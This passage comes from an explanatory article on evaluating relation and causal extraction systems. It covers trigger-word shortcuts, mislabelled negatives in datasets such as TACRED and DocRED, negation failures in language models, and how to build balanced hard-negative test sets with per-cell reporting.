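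For comparison, answering yes to every passage would score 0.76, because 61.4% of the passages are positive. But GPT-5.4 accepted at most about 53 of the 193 negatives (27%), even if all its mistakes were wrong yeses. The scores are somewhat inflated, since Keinan and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model on these same passages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 0.915 on them and 0.844 on a fresh set. Keinan and colleagues also didn't control for trigger words, so many of the negatives may be easy.

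If a large language model, given the same prompt, had a higher false positive rate on negatives that contain a trigger than on negatives that don't, that would be evidence that it relies on triggers.

### PubMedCausal

*PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses 30,000 passages of two to five sentences from medical abstracts found by searching for "causality". Annotators found no causal relation in 86.9% of the passages. Models had to decide whether a passage states any causal relation. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported scores and the share of causal passages.

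| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-causal passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 45% |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 6% |

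Answering yes to everything would give an F1 of 0.23, and the weaker prompted models barely beat that. The gap between PubMedBERT, a small model trained on medical papers, and Llama, which is more than a hundred times larger, may exist because Llama responds to causal vocabulary, but the experiment can't show this.

The search word had to occur in the abstract, but not necessarily in the passage. Many of the negatives may therefore contain no causal word, and Kunle-John and colleagues don't report how many contain one. Llama's false positives could be concentrated in passages with words like "cause" and "effect", or spread evenly across the negatives.

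The two models also had very different preparation. PubMedBERT trained on 15,000 passages from the same corpus, which taught it the annotators' conventions and that most passages are negative. Llama had only a prompt with no examples, and the researchers ran it in quantised form, storing each of its numbers in four bits to save memory, which can make the model less accurate. After fine-tuning, Qwen accepted far fewer of the non-causal passages but also found fewer of the causal ones, as one would expect if the threshold was much of the problem.

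Two annotators agreed on 90% of passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, before an adjudication panel settled the disputed cases. Because positives are so rare, those figures imply that the annotators agreed on only a little over a third of the passages that at least one of them marked as causal. Scoring one annotator against the other in the same way as the models would give an F1 of about 0.54, which makes Llama's 0.41 look less poor. PubMedBERT's 0.74 is higher than the agreement between annotators, which is possible because the adjudicated labels are probably more consistent than either annotator was.

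PubMedBERT is the only model whose results on this task are broken down by trigger. It found 84.4% of the causal passages with an explicit causal marker and 49.6% of those without one, so the model with the best score may itself depend heavily on triggers. But unmarked causal claims are also harder for human readers, and the line between the two groups is blurry, since one of the paper's examples of implicit causation contains the word "Consequently".

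### Sentences that deny a cause

When RoBERTa was trained on the original version of the news corpus that Hagen and colleagues rewrote, it misclassified nearly half of the denials in the validation set as causal claims. It made the same mistake on only 18% of the other non-causal sentences (28 of 155). The model and its threshold were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the sentences. Most of the denials are rewritten causal claims and keep much of the original wording.

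RoBERTa misread an even higher share of denials on the training part of the corpus, 492 of 803 (61%). It had seen the original causal versions of many of these sentences during training. Hagen and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned "A causes B" from one sentence is more likely to accept "A does not cause B" as causal, which would mean it had partly memorised the words.

Training on the rewritten corpus nearly stopped the model from misreading denials, but the model also recognised fewer of the real causal claims, 56 of 80 instead of 63. It may also have learned new keywords. The same team wrote the denials for both training and validation, and in one example the only change was to insert "despite" before "demanding", so a rule that treats "despite" as a sign of denial would classify the sentence correctly.

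These results are about a small model from 2019. Hagen and colleagues used large language models only in informal trials, prompting them to rewrite causal sentences as denials. The models often wrote that A *prevents* B, which is itself a causal claim. That is a reason to check machine-written denials by hand, but the trials didn't measure how well large language models recognize denials.

More recent models have trouble with negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six existing benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", producing 105,048 examples. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" would be a good answer. They then checked whether a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the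 negated one.

The models did so between 37% (Gemma 3 27B) and 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the time. The two closed models in the October 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did so 52% and 40% of the time. The negated question resembles a negative example that contains a trigger word, because it still includes "capital of" and "Spain" but one small word reverses its meaning.

The "not" did affect the models' internal computations. Yoon and colleagues traced its effect in four of the open models, using cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. The negation weakened the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthened parts that favour other answers of the same type, such as other cities. When the model has strong support for the original answer, this weakening may not be enough. Consistent with this, the open models repeated the original answer more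 often when they had initially been more confident in it. If something similar happens when a model reads a statement, denials of well-known facts would be the hardest to recognise, but that is a guess.

There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to relation extraction. The models were choosing an answer rather than judging whether a text states a relation. The questions were also unusual, since hardly anyone would ask what is not the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but a model might still treat the "not" as a mistake and give the answer the user probably wanted. Models may handle "Sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity" much better because it is a normal sentence.

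### Loaded words in the news

In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) ran an analogous test on six leading models of 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. The models had to find passages in news articles that exploit a reader's mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to believe experts. The paper calls these passages "cognitive bias triggers", but they correspond to the relation in relation extraction. Trigger words correspond to what the paper calls surface cues, such as a mention of an expert.

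A passage needs more than a cue to count as a bias. For example, one that cites an expert counts as Authority Bias only if the expert's credentials take the place of evidence. Two trained annotators labelled 50 articles for nine biases, and the first author decided the final labels. The models then had to report which biases each article contained and mark the passages where they appeared.

Given ten annotated articles as examples, the models identified which biases an article contains with F1 scores of 0.64 to 0.69, fairly close to the 0.75 the annotators scored against each other. The models did much worse at marking the passages, where the best score was 0.22, compared with 0.50 between the annotators.

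The models over-reported the three biases with the most obvious cues. Only 9% of the passages they marked for these biases matched a labelled one, and 61% were in text that nobody had labelled for any bias. The last two columns of the table compare how often the cue appeared in the marked passages from that unlabelled text and in random stretches of the same length.

| Bias | Surface cue | What the definition also requires | Articles with the bias: models' average / final labels | Cue in wrongly marked passages | Cue in random text |
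|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity Bias | A negative word | Disproportionate weight on the negative | 39 / 23 | 59% | 20% |
| Authority Bias | A mention of an expert, study or institution | A credential that replaces evidence | 30 / 19 | 59% | 26% |
| Declinism | A reference to the past | An idealised past with its problems left out | 10.5 / 6 | 35% | 11% |

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to the cue rather than the mechanism that makes a passage manipulative. Some errors fit this conclusion. In one article with no labelled bias, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll as Negativity Bias and a sentence citing a public health agency for a fact as Authority Bias.

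The comparison with random text is weaker evidence than it seems. Passages that dwell on bad news nearly always contain negative words, so even a careful reader who defined Negativity Bias slightly more broadly would mark passages that contain such words more often than random text does. The models may have applied a broader definition, because their prompt defined each bias in one line, while the annotators had a full codebook and two rounds of practice. Even with that preparation, one annotator found Negativity Bias in 24 articles and the other in only 11.

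The models' errors could therefore come from following cues, from a vague definition, or from both. Giving the models the full codebook, as Fettach and De Bie propose, would help separate these explanations. Counting the passages that contain a negative word but no bias, and checking how many of them each model leaves unmarked, would also help.

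## Are trigger-bearing negatives a fair test, and how should they be built?

Trigger-bearing negatives are a fair test of whether a system checks the rest of the sentence after finding the trigger, provided that they really are negatives. Some existing collections include mislabelled examples. Even a correctly labelled collection is a poor measure of how often a system errs on ordinary text, and it can still contain other cues. Builders can address each of these problems.

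### Some of the negatives are positives

Annotators overlook some relations, which then end up among the negatives. In the invented counterfactual test from earlier, 300 of 500 "wish" sentences and 25 of 500 "if" sentences are positive. If annotators miss 4% of the positives in each group, they mislabel 12 "wish" sentences and one "if" sentence. Then 12 of the 212 "wish" sentences labeled negative are wrong (5.7%), compared with 1 of the 476 "if" sentences labeled negative (0.2%). The error rates differ, even though annotators are equally careful with both words, because sentences with a strong trigger include more positives to miss.

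Many of the TACRED negatives that systems often get wrong are mislabelled. For *TACRED Revisited*, linguists rechecked the items that at least half of 49 systems had got wrong, and found that about 57% of the negatives among them did express a relation. For example, crowd workers had labelled Benjamin and Michael Chertoff as unrelated in a sentence that calls Benjamin "the cousin of the Director of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff". The linguists also rechecked a control group of items that most systems had got right, and changed none of the 20 negatives in the test set's control group.

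The 57% error rate comes from negatives picked because systems disagreed with their labels, so it doesn't apply to hard negatives in general. Systems disagree with a label when the sentence is difficult, but also when the label is wrong, so this method picks a disproportionate number of mislabeled examples. The published counts imply that the linguists changed roughly 330 test negatives to positives, less than 3% of all the negatives in the test set.

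Correcting the labels raised the systems' average F1 from 62.1 to 70.1. Some of that gain comes from the choice of items to recheck. Items on which the systems and the crowd workers made the same mistake were rarely rechecked, so most of the systems' wrong answers on them still counted as correct.

*Re-TACRED* avoids this by relabelling the whole dataset. The new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences, and three quarters of the changes are from "no relation" to a relation. The F1 scores of three systems rose by an average of 14.3 points. But many of the replaced labels weren't mistakes, because *Re-TACRED* also changed the definitions. For instance, it counts a name and a pronoun for the same person, such as "Holly" and "her", as a relation called "identity". Sentences with such pairs make up nearly 10% of TACRED.

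Comparing only the relations whose definitions did not change is more informative. A SpanBERT model trained on the old labels had a precision of 74.7% on the old test labels and 84.9% on the new ones, while its recall fell slightly. So a large share of its apparent false positives were probably correct, although the researchers had also removed ambiguous sentences, which may have raised precision too.

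The corrections also changed how systems compared. On relations between two people, an older system called PA-LSTM led another, C-GCN, by 10 points on the original labels but trailed it by one point on the corrected labels.

### Unlabelled pairs are not negatives

Missed positives are even more common where nobody has looked at each pair. DocRED is a collection of Wikipedia texts whose labels came partly from the Wikidata database, and two teams had already added missing relations. Heng, Tong and Wong (2026), in *Re2-DocRED*, found many still missing. They first applied rules that infer one relation from another (if A is B's parent, B is A's child), which increased the number of relations in each part of the data by 27% to 29%. For the test set, they also had language models propose further relations and five people check them. The test set grew from 19,526 relations to 29,268.

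A gap like this causes correct answers to be counted as errors. When Heng and colleagues trained a system called AutoRE on the expanded training data, its precision was 49% on the older test set and 67% on the fullest one. The same rules had expanded both the training and test data, so the system had learned to report the kinds of relation that the older test set lacked. If the rules are sound, about 18 percentage points of its apparent error on the older set were correct answers.

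The most extreme figures come from relations in images. Neau (2026), in *RelateAnything*, points out that when annotators label a man as "riding" a horse, he is also "sitting on" it, but they leave that second relation unlabelled. Neau tested a model on the Haystack dataset, whose annotators had inspected 23,174 combinations of an object pair and a relation and marked that the relation doesn't hold. The model's average precision, which is high when it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, was 0.56 against these checked negatives. The same predictions scored 0.035 when every unlabelled pair counted as a negative.

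Missed positives may not explain all of that gap. The two scores are calculated slightly differently, since the higher one ranks predictions within each relation separately. Adding a huge number of unlabelled pairs would also lower precision even if every pair were truly unrelated, as it did when the spouse test grew tenfold. But a builder who leaves pairs unlabelled can't tell how much of a low score comes from the system's errors.

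The remedy is to have people check every negative. Rosenman and colleagues asked annotators a yes-or-no question about one relation at a time, and found this faster and more accurate than having them choose from a list. Yes-or-no questions also remove an ambiguity that Arzt and Hanbury (2024), in *Beyond the Numbers*, found in the *New York Times* data, where "None" can mean that the two entities are unrelated or that they have a relation that isn't on the list.

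Heng and colleagues kept a proposed relation only if all five annotators accepted it, and treated the rest as wrong. Of the relations that at least one annotator accepted, about a fifth were not accepted by all five. In a collection of hard negatives, the same policy would label the most debatable sentences negative and penalise systems for predicting relations that some annotators accepted. A negative should need as much agreement as a positive. It is better to publish the disputed sentences as a separate group than to discard them, because discarding them makes the test easier.

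### Hard cases are not typical cases

Suppose a system wrongly accepts 40% of the negatives that contain "married" and 0.5% of the others. If 2% of the negatives in a newspaper archive contain the word, its false positive rate on the archive is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 1.3%

Someone deciding whether to use the system on the archive needs the false positive rate across all negatives, which is 1.3%. A test made only of trigger-bearing negatives would give 40%. But these negatives cause about 60% of the false positives while making up only 2% of all negatives, so someone trying to improve the system should look at them first.

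Of the 1,017 TACRED errors that the linguists sorted by cause, 155 (15%) were of the kinds that trigger-bearing negatives are meant to expose. In 109 of these, the relation held for someone else. In 35, a word misled the systems, as when they took a man who had secured "working capital" from a company to be its employee. In the other 11, they ignored that the text denied something or expressed it only as a hope. *TACRED Revisited* suggests that this last number is low because TACRED has too few such sentences, so the 15% may reflect the dataset as much as the systems.

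A separate worry is that tests built from a model's mistakes may be unfair. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models and four datasets, two about whether one sentence implies another and two about common sense. They took one model at a time as the "adversary" and trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations. They then removed every test item that most of these classifiers got right and gave the remaining items to all 18 models.

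The remaining items were hard for all the models. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. But the models' ranking depended on the adversary. Nearly every model dropped several places when it was the adversary, and none rose. Stronger adversaries also left more items on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models came to depend on the most debatable labels.

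Some of this reshuffling is unavoidable, because if all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them several places. The adversary's drop is harder to dismiss. Phang and colleagues also saw signs of it in tests that people had written to fool a model. On two rounds of one such test, the targeted model scored clearly below chance, while most other models scored at chance.

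Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such tests favor models that differ from the adversary over models that are better. The test contains sentences the adversary got wrong, so a new model that makes just as many mistakes, but on sentences outside the test, will do well. The test can also omit skills that a competent system needs, because the adversary has already mastered them.

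*Adversarial NLI* (2019) argues for the other side. Its annotators wrote examples to fool a model, and an example counted only if another person could classify it correctly. The annotators were good at finding weaknesses, and the models became more robust over three rounds. The paper suggests that the procedure could also work with hard negatives retrieved by search and verified by people.

Trigger-bearing negatives avoid being unfair to one model if the builder chooses them by the words they contain. CRE does not avoid this problem, because its builders picked sentences where a SpanBERT model gave suspicious answers. A builder who needs a model to find candidates can at least use several different ones, and should leave them out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues note that combining models in this way would not solve the problem of disputed labels.

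Neither choice makes a hard sample representative, so a benchmark also needs a natural sample, scored separately. Bowman and Dahl propose something similar, a conventional benchmark for frequent use with occasional adversarial competitions. Combining the two samples into a single score hides differences between systems. For example, KnowBERT had a higher F1 than SpanBERT on the corrected TACRED test, 79.3 to 78.0, but SpanBERT led 61.9 to 58.7 when *TACRED Revisited* gave more weight to items that more of the 49 systems had missed.

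### Names and other cues that remain

Balancing the triggers does not remove other cues in the item, such as the names of the entities. TACRED's 15,509 test items have only 420 different subjects, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 items. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model LUKE, given only the two names without the rest of the sentence, got more than 70% of items right. This result is weaker evidence if it includes the "no relation" items, which make up most of the test.

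They then replaced the names of people and organisations with others from Wikipedia and called the result EntRED. LUKE's F1 fell from 72.7 to 45.0. In one negative example, a finance ministry spokesperson mentions a loan from the ADF. After the replacement, the two names were "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", and LUKE predicted that one was a member of the other. The sentence doesn't state this, but "Willingboro Chapter" sounds like a branch of the association.

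EntRED shows that names can mislead LUKE, but LUKE's score on it is closer to a worst case than to the score after a single round of name changes. Wang and colleagues kept replacing the names in the items that the model still got right, for up to 200 rounds. If each new name had only a 0.3% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, independently of the others, just 55% of the right answers would remain after 200 rounds.

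A less adversarial check is to swap the names within a sentence. "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John" becomes "John was born in 1561, the son of Ed". The pair of Ed and 1561 is then positive in one version and negative in the other, so a model can't label both correctly from the names alone.

### Relations without a trigger

Trigger-bearing negatives also don't test whether a system recognizes relations expressed without trigger words. "Ana and Ben exchanged vows in 2010" states a marriage without "married", "wife" or "husband". A system that rejects every sentence without a listed trigger would miss it but could still classify all the negatives correctly.

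Collecting such sentences is slow. In the Amazon reviews, only 1.5% of the added trigger-free sentences were counterfactual, so finding 100 at that rate would mean labelling about 6,500. A builder can instead look for sentences that mention a couple known to be married but contain no listed trigger, and have people check them, or can write new sentences.

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) does the latter for emotions, with 192 short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it, each paired with a matched neutral version. In one story, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund in six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the people and papers are the same, but the fund has grown and the six transactions are deposits.

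Keeman checked the stories by running three existing programs on them, and this check is the part that is useful for relation extraction. A lexicon of emotion words matched a slightly smaller share of the words in the emotional stories (6.0%) than in the neutral ones (7.1%). A program that adds up positive and negative words still partly separated the two groups, because it counted words like "died" and "wrong", which describe the situation without naming an emotion. A neural classifier rated the emotional stories as more emotional, but identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of 90 texts that contained emotion words.

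That last contrast probably exaggerates the effect of removing the words, because the classifier had seven labels for eight target emotions and the 90 texts came from another collection. The stories also have a single author. But the second check shows that removing the listed keywords doesn't remove every word that helps. "Exchanged vows" has the same problem, because "vows" is nearly as good a sign of marriage as "married". A matched negative such as "Ana and Ben exchanged emails in 2010" keeps everything else the same, and a negative such as "Ana broke the vows she made to Ben as his business partner" would stop a system from just adding "vows" to its list.

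### Four cells

A complete test has four kinds of item, because the trigger may be present or absent and the relation may be expressed or not. The table compares a keyword rule, which predicts the relation whenever a trigger is present, with a hypothetical system that is 85% accurate on each kind. The item counts are invented, but their proportions resemble those of a dataset whose builder ignored triggers.

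| Kind of item | Items | Keyword rule | Imaginary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, relation expressed | 400 | 100% | 85% |
| Trigger, relation not expressed | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| No trigger, relation expressed | 50 | 0% | 85% |
| No trigger, relation not expressed | 500 | 100% | 85% |
| All items | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Average of the four kinds | | 50% | 85% |

The keyword rule has the higher overall accuracy, 90% to 85%, even though it gets every item wrong in two of the four cells. If each cell had 250 items, its overall accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

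Filling the cells equally isn't enough if some triggers still have higher positive rates than others, so the builder has to match the rate for each trigger separately. The builder can also use the z-statistic to look for other words that have become predictive. Matching also keeps systems from learning to always reject a trigger, which was the concern about "storm" in MAVEN.

### Labelling every pair and editing sentences

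Rosenman and colleagues recommend that test sets include all the relevant pairs of entities in each sentence. If that is too expensive, they suggest labelling at least the pairs with the same entity types as the chosen pair. For "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John, and his wife Mary", that means labelling the pairs that join 1561 to Ed, John and Mary. CRE has 3.7 candidate pairs per sentence on average, so labelling them all takes nearly four times as many decisions as labelling one. The positives and negatives then share every word, so no rule based on words alone can separate them.

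A system could still pick the person nearest to "born". Adding "Ed, the son of John, was born in 1561" guards against this, because John is nearer to "born" but the right answer is Ed.

Edited pairs serve the same purpose for denials and other changes of meaning. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items that usually reverse the right answer. One item says that an astronaut followed a normal progression "once she was picked", and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. They did this for ten datasets and found that about a week of one person's work often produced around 1,000 items. Models scored up to 25 points lower on the edited items than on the originals.

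For a trigger test, the edit should leave the trigger in place, as in "Ana married Ben" and "Ana almost married Ben". If every edit reverses the label and the builder keeps both versions, the positive rates match at 50%. The 500 "wish" sentences had 300 positives, so their edited versions would have 200, for a total of 500 out of 1,000. The "if" sentences had 25 positives, so their edited versions would have 475, which also makes 500 out of 1,000.

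The set also needs positives like "Ana married Ben almost at once", so that "almost" doesn't become a new cue, as "had" could in the edited "if" sentences.

Gardner and colleagues score these sets by consistency, which gives credit only if the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. A rule that uses only the trigger gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Random guessing would have a consistency of 25%.

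They advise dataset builders to write the edits themselves before releasing the dataset, since the builders know best what it should test. They also advise against showing editors a model's answers while they work, because the edits would come to reflect that model's peculiarities. They seem to see no harm in trying a model on a few early edits to learn which kinds are worth the time.

### Baselines, cell sizes and documentation

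Before releasing the test, the builder should train a keyword-only baseline, whose input is just the list of triggers that occur in each example, and publish its score next to those of the other models. On a balanced test, this baseline should do no better than guessing. Many of the cues that the trigger list misses would be caught by two more baselines, one given all the words without their order and the other given only the names and types of the entities.

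A benchmark should then report each system's accuracy separately for each cell, along with the number of items in it. With 100 items, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and with 400 items about 5. A few hundred hard negatives can reveal a difference that would take a far larger natural sample, full of easy negatives, to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

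Averages over relations can mislead, like averages over cells. Arzt and Hanbury found that nearly half of the positives in the *New York Times* data express a single relation, one place containing another, while the relation between a company and its industry has just one example. They ask for per-relation results and documentation of how builders selected items and instructed annotators. TACRED's builders, for example, didn't fully explain how they chose its sentences, or what annotators should do when a sentence expressed several relations. For a trigger test, the documentation should also include the trigger list, the search queries, and how many matches the builders discarded and why.
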